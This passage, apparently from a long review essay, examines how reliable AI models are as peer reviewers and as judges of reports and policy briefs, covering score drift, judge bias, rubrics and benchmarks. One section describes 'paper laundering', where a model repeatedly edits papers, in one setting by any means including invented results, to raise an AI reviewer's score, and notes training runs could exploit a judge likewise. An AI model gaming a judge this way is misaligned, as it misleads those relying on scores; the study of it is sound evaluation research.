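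In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, the sociologist Erz (2026) also objects that a language model generated the aspects on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, that few of the papers used qualitative methods, and that the editors may have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects. The first objection does little to weaken the check of factual claims, which did not depend on those aspects. The others limit how far the result extends beyond quantitative social science.

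Other comparisons are mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to an optional survey, which drew 5,834 responses, preferred the AI reviews on criteria including technical accuracy and suggestions for research. But the AI reviews were longer than readers wanted and poor at separating important problems from minor ones. These weaknesses fit the suspicion that the limit of five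 criticisms in the study of *Nature* journals made the AI reviewers look better than they were.

AI reviewers repeat each other more than human reviewers do, so adding more of them adds less variety. In Kim and colleagues' data, two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism in about 21% of possible pairings, against 3% for two humans. Three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same point as only 46% of those criticisms. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

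So one AI reviewer could be useful on a human panel, but members of an all-AI panel would often make the same mistakes, which is the weakness Cortes and Lawrence warned about.

### How far can anyone trust an AI reviewer's score?

The simplest test of a score is whether the same reviewer would give it again. A team at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 papers from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, ten times each under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for roughly a third.

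The scores varied little between runs, though Voss treats the variation as a basic failure. Depending on the model, scores for 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten runs. A conference could also run a model ten times and use the average, which it can't do with a human reviewer.

Differences between models are harder to fix. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 ICLR papers. Four rated 80% to 99% of the papers as a weak accept or better, while the other two did so for only 7% to 17%. The conference accepted 27.4% of submissions that year. The models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66.

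The two most consistent reviewers in that study, Jev and Sonnet, changed their rating on a second review in only 5% and 6% of cases when asked for a rating alone. But Jev was among the most generous reviewers, rating 99% of papers at least a weak accept, while Sonnet was one of the two harsh ones. A conference that relied on Jev would have made nearly the opposite decisions from one that relied on Sonnet.

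A new version of the same model can change the verdicts. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions. The share of papers on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points from an earlier to a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points from an earlier to a later version of Gemini. An acceptance threshold that worked for the earlier version would therefore not work for the later one.

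A change in the average would matter less if the models still ranked papers well. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) distinguishes between matching the human average, coming close to the human score on each paper, and putting papers in a similar order. A rule that ignores the paper can do the first two. Hatzel and colleagues found that giving every submission 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 missed the average human score by 0.68 points, while GPT-5.4 with its best instructions missed by 0.69.

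The evidence on ranking is more favourable to AI. Guo asked three models to estimate each paper's percentile among submissions, and these estimates correlated with two human reviewers' scores at 0.17 to 0.21, more strongly than a third human reviewer's scores did. The margins of error are wide and include zero. The models' ordinary scores could do little to rank papers, because they were a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews.

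Some models are much worse than others at ranking papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT-5 scored accepted ICLR papers higher than rejected ones by about half the margin that human reviewers did, while a Llama and a Qwen model scored the two groups almost the same.

Stronger results should be read with caution, because a model may recognise a paper and recall how well it was received. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports that the best AI system picked the better of two papers 83.0% of the time, as measured by signals such as citations and acceptance. Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the first author of 27 papers from the previous year's conference when given only their titles. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognised, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected.

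Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues of 1,404 conference submissions. The combined ratings of eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

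Wei's team also had nine models make the final decision on each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews because the conference had used them to reach its decision. A fairer test would have used new reviews from people who had no part in that decision.

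### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

Authors who expect an AI model to review their paper can ask one for a review first and edit the paper until the score improves. Baumann and colleagues (2026) called this "paper laundering". According to Hatzel and colleagues, Baumann's team showed that a single instruction to improve a paper using AI reviews can raise its scores substantially. Hatzel and colleagues object that the instruction did not limit the model to cosmetic changes, so some papers may have changed in substance.

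Their own experiment controlled the edits more tightly. A model reviewed each of the 984 papers, edited it in response and reviewed it again, for ten rounds. In one setting, the model could make only superficial changes, such as simplifying a sentence. Another setting had the same list of permitted edits, but its instructions neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. In the third, the model had to get the paper accepted by any means, which could include inventing results. A second check rejected edits that were not on the permitted list.

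Overall scores rose for 36% of the papers, though the method worked only in some settings. None of the settings involved new experiments, so any legitimate gain could come only from clearer presentation, which helps readers but doesn't improve the research itself.

The 36% doesn't estimate how many authors could fool a conference, because the same model, Qwen3.6-35B, edited the papers and scored them, with the same reviewing instructions in both roles. Real authors would have to guess which model the conference used. Some scores would also have risen by chance, since an AI reviewer often gives a different score when it reads the same paper twice. But the test used only ten rounds of editing, while a training run can try millions of drafts against one judge.

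Authors adapt to human reviewers as well. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes reviewers turning helpful habits, such as registering a study's plan in advance, into universal requirements. Authors then put more effort into signalling rigour and less into better theory or exploratory work, which earn them no credit. An automated check of the same habits would strengthen that incentive, even if people still made the final decision.

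### Why useful comments and trustworthy scores are different

A reviewer's comments can be useful even when the score is nearly meaningless, because the author can check the comments. If an AI reviewer writes that a table contradicts the text, the author can look at the table, and loses only a few minutes if the comment is wrong. A review with three valuable criticisms and two mistaken ones is therefore worth having, provided someone can tell which are which.

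Nobody can check a score in this way. It depends on how the reviewer weighed every strength and weakness against the others, and it is useful only if the reviewer applied the same standard to other papers. A score may also include a prediction. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the review form for ICML, a third large machine-learning conference. On that form, a "weak accept" is reserved for papers whose contribution others will probably build on. The citation data from NeurIPS suggest that human reviewers are bad at predicting this.

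Models that judge AI-written reviews also agree more when they have an answer key. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in papers and had three models decide whether an AI review had found them. The models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, because they could compare the review with a list of the planted errors. Three models also judged whether the problems that AI reviewers raised in unaltered papers were real. They had no list for this task, and their verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58.

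A missed problem also matters more to an editor than to an author. Wei's team found that even all eight AI reviews combined missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. An author who receives a dozen good suggestions is better off despite those gaps, but an editor might accept a paper because the AI reviewers overlooked its one fatal flaw. Turner similarly argues that AI reviews can help authors improve a paper while an accountable person decides what to publish. King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better revisions, so even the claim that they help authors needs a direct test.

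Reinforcement learning needs the score, which is the weaker part of a review. Suppose an AI reviewer notes that the congestion memo never mentions truck traffic on the Cross-Bronx Expressway, and gives it 7 out of 10. The mayor's analyst can look up the traffic figures and decide whether the omission matters. A training run would use only the 7 and make the model more likely to write whatever the reviewer scores higher.

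## How are reports, policy analyses and summaries scored, and can a model be the judge?

Researchers score long documents in four main ways. They compare the wording with a reference text, give the whole document a single score, choose the better of two documents, or work through a checklist. Experts are slow and expensive, so a language model usually does the scoring. Model judges do fairly well when applying a stated criterion or separating strong work from weak, but much worse when choosing between two competent reports. Changing the judge can also change which system appears to be best.

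### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic scores come from research on translation and summarisation. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, compares a summary with a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts the words the two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

Suppose the reference summary of the congestion memo reads "the charge reduced truck traffic". A summary that reads "the charge increased truck traffic" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8 on ROUGE-1. "Fewer lorries came after tolling began" means much the same as the reference but scores zero because it shares no words with it.

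Wu, Furnas and colleagues (*Sci2Pol*, 2025) found this weakness in policy briefs, which explain a scientific paper to policymakers. They reworded the recommendations of an expert's brief about central banks without changing the meaning. The two versions scored only 0.41 on ROUGE-1 and 0.16 on ROUGE-2, where identical texts would score 1.

A newer measure, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms count as similar. However, its score can fall only slightly even when most of a text is deleted. Wu and colleagues took a model's brief on the same central bank study and deleted its sections one by one. The complete brief scored 0.864 against the expert's version. Without its methods and recommendations it scored 0.869, and the title alone scored 0.826.

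Similarity scores can even rank the least accurate model highest. In *POLIS-Bench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models questions about government policies. They measured how similar each answer was to a reference answer and used a model to judge whether the answer was correct. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest similarity (0.71) and the lowest accuracy (40%). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy (77%) with a similarity of 0.65. Yang and colleagues think some models earn high similarity by repeating clauses from the policy without answering the question.

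### One mark, two reports or a checklist

A judge can instead read the whole document and score it out of 100. This method considers meaning and needs no reference text, but a score of 80 has no fixed meaning. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the best of several long research reports on the same question. When the models scored reports one at a time, their scores clustered around a few values, most often 80 and 85.

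Models picked the better of two reports more often when they compared them directly than when they scored each one separately, by an average of 24.8 percentage points. For example, one version of Qwen3-235B judged 81% of pairs correctly when it compared the reports and 52.5% when it scored them separately. Ties explain part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues counted a tie as a wrong answer. Settling ties with a coin toss would have made half of them correct, on average.

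Comparison has drawbacks too. Ranking ten reports by comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. DeepConsult, a set of 103 questions mostly about business, reduces the number by comparing every system only with OpenAI's Deep Research product. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results in which Google's rival product won 61% of these comparisons, tied 31% and lost 8%. A win shows only that one report is better than another, and both could be poor.

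A checklist, or rubric, breaks the judgement into smaller ones. In ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, specialists wrote an average of 14 criteria per question and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. A report's score is its coverage:

coverage = total weight of the covered criteria / total weight of all criteria

One question is whether small models gain more from reinforcement learning or from distillation (learning from a larger model's outputs). The criteria for scoring reports on this question are worth 18 points in total. One report covered criteria worth 10 points and scored 0.56, and another covered 6 points and scored 0.33.

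A checklist lets a person see where every point in the score came from and dispute it. But the score doesn't reflect anything the criteria leave out, and the criteria may be the wrong ones. A checklist of facts to mention can also miss faults that only show up when the document is read as a whole. For example, a memo on congestion charging could cover every listed fact and still recommend a charge in its summary and oppose it in its conclusion.

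### How DeepResearch Bench scores a report

DeepResearch Bench combines a checklist with a comparison. It sets 100 research tasks at PhD level in 22 fields, and its standard judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scoring a report takes four steps:

1. The judge decides how much four qualities should count for this task: comprehensiveness, insight, following the instructions, and readability. It does this several times, and the benchmark averages the weights.
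2. For each quality, the judge writes specific criteria and weights them.
3. The judge marks both the new report and a high-quality reference report on every criterion.
4. A formula turns the two weighted totals into a score.

score = 100 × new report's total / (new report's total + reference report's total)

A report that matches the reference scores 50. If the new report earns 8 out of 10 and the reference earns 7, the score is 100 × 8/(8 + 7), or 53.3. This formula keeps most scores close to 50, so a small gap in scores can represent a substantial difference in marks. On a task about how the world's wealthiest governments invest, one report scored 55.3 and another 48.0. The judge had given the first about 24% more marks than the reference and the second about 8% fewer.

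The formula can also hide that both reports are weak, because the score is 50 whether each earns 4 out of 10 or 8 out of 10.

A separate check compares statements in the report with the sources they cite. It measures the share of citations that support their statement and the average number of supporting citations per report. Zhu and colleagues list both kinds of result for several systems, including their own, FS-Researcher, which they ran with three models.

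| System | Report score | Citation accuracy | Supported citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.5 | 75% | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 49.7 | 78% | 165 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | 50.6 | 35% | 22 |
| FS-Researcher, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 78% | 57 |
| FS-Researcher, using GPT-5 | 52.8 | 60% | 113 |
| FS-Researcher, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.9 | 76% | 140 |

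The report score and citation accuracy measure different things. LangChain's system beat Google's on the report score, but its citations were less trustworthy than Google's, and about two-thirds of them failed the check.

Citation accuracy is also an imperfect measure. Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-5 tends to put several citations at the end of a paragraph, which makes it harder to match each one with the right statement, so some of its failures may be due to formatting. A citation also passes if the source supports the sentence but is wrong, like the forecast of more trucks on the Cross-Bronx Expressway.

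### What policy benchmarks leave out

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from 85 scientific papers whose authors had also written a policy brief about them. Its 18 tasks include putting sentences in order, summarising sections, checking claims and writing a full brief. A model judges each full brief on whether it includes the key findings and context, takes every claim from the paper, is easy for a policymaker to read, and makes concrete recommendations.

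These criteria can catch serious faults. GPT-4o summarised a paper about removing carbon dioxide from the air and left out its central numbers, such as the extra 0.5 billion tonnes a year that governments had proposed to remove by 2030. Another model, Qwen3-8B, summarised a paper about who profits from carbon removal and added recommendations the paper never made, including public ownership.

But the benchmark tests only whether a brief represents a paper faithfully, which is just one part of policy analysis. A model that accurately repeats a bad recommendation would probably score well. Wu and colleagues also point out that every brief covers a single paper, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can combine many sources. The congestion memo requires that skill, because its author has to decide what to believe when the transport agency's traffic figures differ from an independent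 analyst's.

Yang and colleagues had a model write three kinds of question about 1,000 Chinese and English policy texts from official websites: finding and explaining a clause, proposing a solution to a problem, and judging whether something complies with the rules. The answer to every question, even those that ask for a solution, comes from the policy text, so the questions can test whether a model knows which vehicles are exempt from a congestion charge, but not whether it can judge if the exemption is a good idea.

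This narrow focus also makes the test easy to train for. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,500 questions from the same collection raised its accuracy on new questions from about 53% to about 96%.

Yang and colleagues describe policy analysis as weighing trade-offs and competing perspectives, but neither benchmark requires a model to do that, to forecast a policy's effects, or to choose between conflicting studies.

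### Testing judges against experts

Most tests of model judges use answers of a few hundred words. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested them on much longer documents, averaging about 9,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six collections of documents that experts had scored, ranked or compared. The documents include creative writing and scientific surveys, which summarise the research in a field.

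The table gives the average accuracy of eight judges (seven models, one of them run in two modes). For most of the collections, accuracy means how often the judge ranked two documents in the same order as the experts. In the last row, it means how often the judge was right about whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the correct answer.

| Documents | No guidance | With criteria | With a reference |
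|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports as plain text, in Chinese | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports with original layout, in Chinese and English | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Scientific surveys: structure | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Scientific surveys: content | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Medical reviews: insight | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | Not tested |
| Reasoning with a final answer | 55% | 55% | 82% |

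Chen and colleagues counted a judge as wrong when it gave two documents the same score, unless the experts had also tied them. They also counted it as wrong when a document was too long for it or it refused to score one. Figures below 50% therefore don't necessarily mean that the judges preferred worse documents.

Accuracy improved most clearly when the reference contained a correct answer to look up. Criteria raised accuracy on research reports but lowered it on the content of scientific surveys. They made no difference for creative writing, where experts had chosen between pairs of pieces for qualities such as style and emotional effect. The best judge agreed with the experts on 64% of those pairs.

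Two of the mistakes involved reports that covered a lot of material without answering the question. A chemist asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it was general background and only a few sentences addressed the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Another report confused two technical features with similar names, and the same judge gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

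A generally stronger model is not always a better judge. GPT-5.2 did worse on average than Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, and Qwen3-32B's own average fell when it reasoned at length before answering. Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest models available by late 2026, which may do better.

### What judges reward instead

Liu and colleagues looked more closely at why judges go wrong. They selected reports of similar length and quality, so the choices were difficult. Models scored each report against detailed criteria, and those scores determined which report was labelled better. Three annotators with PhDs or in PhD programmes then ranked the reports using the same criteria. The annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion.

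The judges did not see the criteria. Seven large language models chose the labelled winner in 75% to 92% of direct comparisons. GPT-4.1 scored highest, but it may have had an advantage because it had helped score some of the reports at an early stage. Older reward models, which produce a number without written reasoning, never passed 68%.

Liu and colleagues then examined 52 wrong verdicts on 20 hard cases that at least two of three judges had misjudged:

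| Main cause of the wrong verdict | Verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rewarded features unrelated to the criteria | 33 | 63.5% |
| The judge lacked or misunderstood a fact | 4 | 7.7% |
| The judge overlooked missing or invented sources | 4 | 7.7% |
| The judge mistook length or good organisation for quality | 4 | 7.7% |
| Other, where the judge gave no reasoning | 7 | 13.5% |

Some of the judgements counted in the first row are defensible. In the distillation question, all three judges chose the report that scored 0.33. It cited 32 different sources, whereas the labelled winner relied on one older system and a blog. The judges liked its recent sources and measured results, while the criteria gave more weight to explaining why distillation works better. A human reader could reasonably have agreed with the judges, so the 63.5% partly measures how often the judges' priorities differed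 from those in the criteria.

Other errors are harder to defend. Two reports on Chinese cinema gave a film's takings as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, so that is about 15.4 billion yuan, or $2.1 billion. In one report, Qwen3-235B misread the figure as 154 billion yuan and called it fabricated, but it didn't object to the same figure in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references for its specific details, even though the model noted that the citations might not be real.

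The 52 verdicts are a small sample of deliberately hard cases. When a model sorted all of the judges' wrong verdicts into the same categories, 61.5% fell into the first, so that category's share doesn't seem to depend on which cases were chosen.

Qwen3-235B made most of the factual misunderstandings, and DeepSeek-V3 made most of the errors about organisation. A panel of different models could outvote such mistakes. It would help less with the largest category of error, departing from the criteria, because all three judges did this at about the same rate. Giving judges the criteria addresses this more directly, and it raised accuracy on both sets of research reports in LongJudgeBench.

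### Order, length and familiar style

Researchers measure order bias by showing a judge the same two documents twice, in opposite orders. A judge that always chose the first document would contradict itself on every pair, and one that chose at random would do so on half. Chen and colleagues found that, on creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 79% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. On medical reviews, the rate ranged from 21% to 56%.

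A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. Chen and colleagues averaged the results from both orders, so a judge earned half a point when it contradicted itself on a pair. If neither judge declared ties, their overall scores imply that GPT-4o-mini was right on about 55% of the pairs where it chose the same piece both times, and Kimi-K2.6 on about 57%. Kimi-K2.6 mostly avoided order bias but was still little better than chance at picking the piece the experts preferred.

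A simple protection against position bias is to count a win only if the judge chooses the same document in both orders, as King and Worthington did with peer reviews. But under this rule, only about a fifth of the creative writing pairs judged by GPT-4o-mini would have a winner.

Length bias is harder to measure because a longer report may contain more useful material. Researchers can compare how often the judge and human raters choose the longer of two documents, or add padding to a document and see whether its score rises. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%.

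*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge could recognise answers of the wrong length, using 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known labels. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, so it would rarely penalise padding.

A judge may also prefer writing that resembles its own. Researchers can measure this by comparing how often the judge and human readers choose text from the judge's own model over another model's, using the same pairs. The human choices help distinguish bias from cases where the judge's model produced the better text.

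The deep research results show no sign of a strong preference of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the standard judge for DeepResearch Bench, yet FS-Researcher scored slightly lower when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro than when it ran on GPT-5 or Claude. This is weak evidence because, without human ratings, we can't tell whether the Gemini version deserved an even lower score.

Using a judge from another company guards against the judge favouring its own text, but it may still favour AI writing in general. Wu and colleagues tested this by having two people write three policy briefs each. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave their briefs average scores of 93.5 and 95.1, compared with 89.6 for the best model on the full set. The judge didn't favour AI writing in this test, but six briefs are too few to show whether it does in general.

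### When the choice of judge changes the ranking

Rao and Callison-Burch scored three companies' research products on all 65 questions in ResearcherBench. They had two judges grade the same reports against the same criteria, and compared the results with those the benchmark's creators had obtained from an older judge.

| Research product | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original results) |
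|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok 3 | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

The two newer judges agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts (Cohen's kappa of 0.53). They disagreed on 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, which is what a reader most wants from a policy report. That was about twice the rate for criteria about listing items or going into depth.

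Both newer judges ranked Gemini's product first, whereas the original results put OpenAI's slightly ahead. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Gemini's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant. If the two products were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 0.3% of the time. With Gemini 3 Flash, the lead was smaller and the corresponding figure was 22%. That result is compatible with Claude's, but chance could easily explain it.

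The Gemini product's lead was smaller with the Gemini judge (0.039) than with the Claude judge (0.072). A preference for its own company's product would produce the opposite pattern.

Switching judges changed the scores by more than the difference between the top two products. OpenAI's score rose by 0.15 when Gemini 3 Flash replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. A ranking that mixed scores from the two judges could therefore put a worse product first just because its judge gave higher scores.

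### Why some studies find close agreement

Model judges look much better in other studies. In Patwardhan and colleagues' comparison of professional work, an automated grader agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another. Wu and colleagues report perfect agreement between their judge and a political expert on ten summaries.

Some of the difference arises because model judges, like experts, agree more on narrow questions. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark university chemistry answers of about 120 words against yes-or-no criteria. The model matched the human graders on 78% of verdicts, and on 81% after seeing five marked examples.

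Reported agreement also depends on whether researchers count near misses. In the artificial chatbot conversations, the same judge matched the label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four qualities with graded scales, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the exact label only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step 85% to 93% of the time.

The range of quality among the summaries used to test a judge can matter even more. Wu and colleagues gave their expert the five summaries the judge scored highest and the five it scored lowest. The expert's verdicts show that the judge can separate these two groups, but not that it can rank the summaries in between.

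A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an expert and a judge each mark reports out of 10, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. If two reports differ by 3 points in true quality, each rater picks the better one 98% of the time, and they agree on 97% of such pairs. If the reports differ by half a point, each rater picks the better one only 64% of the time, and they agree on 54% of pairs, although their errors are no larger.

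Agreement also depends on who the human raters are and how they rate. Liu and colleagues asked annotators to use the same criteria as the models that had produced the labels, and removed cases where the annotators completely disagreed with those models. This made the labels more consistent, but it also removed some of the cases where human and model judgments of quality differ. That may partly explain why judges did better on Liu and colleagues' closely matched reports than on the documents in LongJudgeBench, where the labels came from experts' own scores and preferences.

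The most useful way to test whether a model can replace an expert is to compare it with a second expert who reads the same documents under the same instructions. If two experts agree on 70% of close pairs, a model that agrees with them on 68% is nearly as good a substitute as another expert. But 68% would be poor on a set where experts agree 95% of the time.

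## Does a rubric measure quality?

A judge that matches an expert on every item of a rubric may still be scoring the wrong things. Human-written rubrics for a particular task are good at catching work that fails a basic requirement, but much weaker at ranking competent work and judging an argument as a whole. Model-written rubrics often leave out the requirements that matter most.

### Reliability and validity

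A score is reliable if different raters, or the same rater on another day, give the same mark. It is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Suppose a rubric for the congestion memo gave one point for each cited source. Any two raters would count the same number, so the score would be almost perfectly reliable, but a memo with 60 citations could still give the mayor bad advice.

An unreliable score can't be very valid, because random variation is unrelated to quality. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with true quality can't exceed the square root of its reliability. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, so their correlation with true quality could be at most √0.58, or 0.76.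 The average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96, which raises the maximum correlation to 0.98. But averaging would not remove a preference that the professors shared. The review also cites studies in which grades rose with an essay's length, its legal jargon and the legibility of its handwriting.

Content validity concerns what is in the rubric. The criteria should cover what matters in a memo of this kind, in roughly the right proportions, and nothing else. A rubric with nine criteria on traffic and revenue and none on who pays would fall short. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, use a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether a criterion is essential, and the content validity ratio is:

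ratio = (number who say "essential" − half the panel) / half the panel

If nine of ten transport economists think the memo must give a range for its revenue forecast, that criterion's ratio is (9 − 5) / 5, or 0.8. If only two think the memo needs a glossary, the glossary criterion's ratio is −0.6.

Criterion validity is how well the scores match an outside measure. ("Criterion" here means that measure, not an item in the rubric.) For the memo, the measure could be the accuracy of its traffic forecast. Outcomes are imperfect measures of quality, though. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts favour the other side. A careful traffic forecast can likewise turn out wrong because of a recession.

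The survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues describes a study that compared rubric scores with the rate at which a business converted contacts into customers. Some parts of the rubric correlated strongly with that rate and others hardly at all. Including the weakly correlated parts made the total score a worse predictor of the rate.

Construct validity is the broadest of these ideas. A rubric has it if its total score reflects the quality of the policy analysis rather than something that often accompanies quality, such as length. Researchers can test this by editing a memo. The score should not rise if they add two pages of irrelevant background, and it should fall if they delete the step that connects the evidence to the recommendation.

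### What examiners learned about rubrics

Teachers and examiners studied rubrics long before AI developers adopted them. They use both holistic marking, which gives a single overall mark, and analytic marking, which gives separate marks for separate qualities. Analytic marking takes longer but shows students where they lost points. The yes-or-no checklists common in AI research split the assessment into even smaller parts.

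According to Nagl's review, rubrics make graders agree more, especially when the rubric is analytic, written for a specific task, and accompanied by sample answers or training. Graders can differ widely without a rubric. In a German mock law exam, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

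Raters using the same rubric still differ in how strict they are and how they interpret each criterion. A rater's overall impression also influences the marks on individual criteria, which is called the halo effect. Ten marks that look independent may therefore largely reflect one opinion. For example, a reader who admires the memo's prose might tick "considers alternatives" after a passing mention of bus lanes.

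Examiners don't rely on the rubric alone in high-stakes exams. Graders practise on the same scripts, and organisers mix in scripts with known marks to identify graders whose standards have drifted. Two people mark each answer independently, and someone then resolves any differences.

### Rubrics by people and rubrics by models

Writing a new rubric for every task is expensive, so developers often have a model do it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost this way in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about subjects such as coding and science, each labelled with the answer that people had preferred. They chose pairs that are easy to misjudge, for instance because the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long or sounded more confident. Annotators then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing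 either answer.

Two people judged 100 of these pairs. They picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics that Google's Gemini had written. When Gemini was the judge, the figures were 83% and 54%. So Gemini did much better with a human-written rubric than people did with Gemini's rubric.

With 100 pairs, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points either way, too small to explain a 31-point gap. But the experiment didn't test people judging without a rubric, so the 61% doesn't show that a bad rubric is worse than none.

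Zhang and colleagues did include that condition for model judges:

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric by the judge itself | Rubric by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two judges did worse than that without a rubric because the pairs were chosen to mislead them, and rubrics would probably help less on ordinary pairs.

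A model-written rubric can reverse a judge's verdict. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate. The model-written rubric rewarded a correct calculation, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate. Similarly, an answer could score highly for giving a mayor a confident estimate of how much a $9 charge would raise, even though the mayor hadn't said which vehicles are exempt.

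Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the criteria that people had written. Having a model write more rubrics for the same request did not help much, but adding more human criteria improved accuracy, from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge.

Model-written rubrics can also reduce accuracy. In a test cited in Chen and colleagues' survey, GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.6% with no rubric and 42.9% with model-written rubrics.

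Experts can write bad rubrics too, but it is hard to say how often. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks with the judgments of a five-member panel simulated by GPT-5.5. In 10 of the rubrics, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. But models often misjudge which requirements matter, so some of those 10 rubrics may have been weighted correctly.

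### When reliability and validity move apart

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added detail to a rubric in stages and measured the effect on reliability and validity. Five model judges scored 45 research reports, and two experts in the relevant subject rated each report independently. The judges began with a single overall score. They then received broad dimensions such as analytical soundness, then 101 specific items, and finally an expert's guidance on what a report on that question should contain.

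| What the judges used | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Pairs ranked as the experts ranked them | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 0.46 | 68% | 0.63 |
| Broad dimensions | 0.32 | 77% | 0.66 |
| 101 specific items | 0.33 | 76% | 0.64 |
| Specific items and expert guidance | 0.55 | 84% | 0.73 |

Breaking the overall score into parts made it less reliable, as agreement among the judges fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The whole drop came with the broad dimensions, and the finer items made almost no difference. Over the same steps, the judges ranked more pairs of reports in the same order as the experts, so by that measure the scores became more valid.

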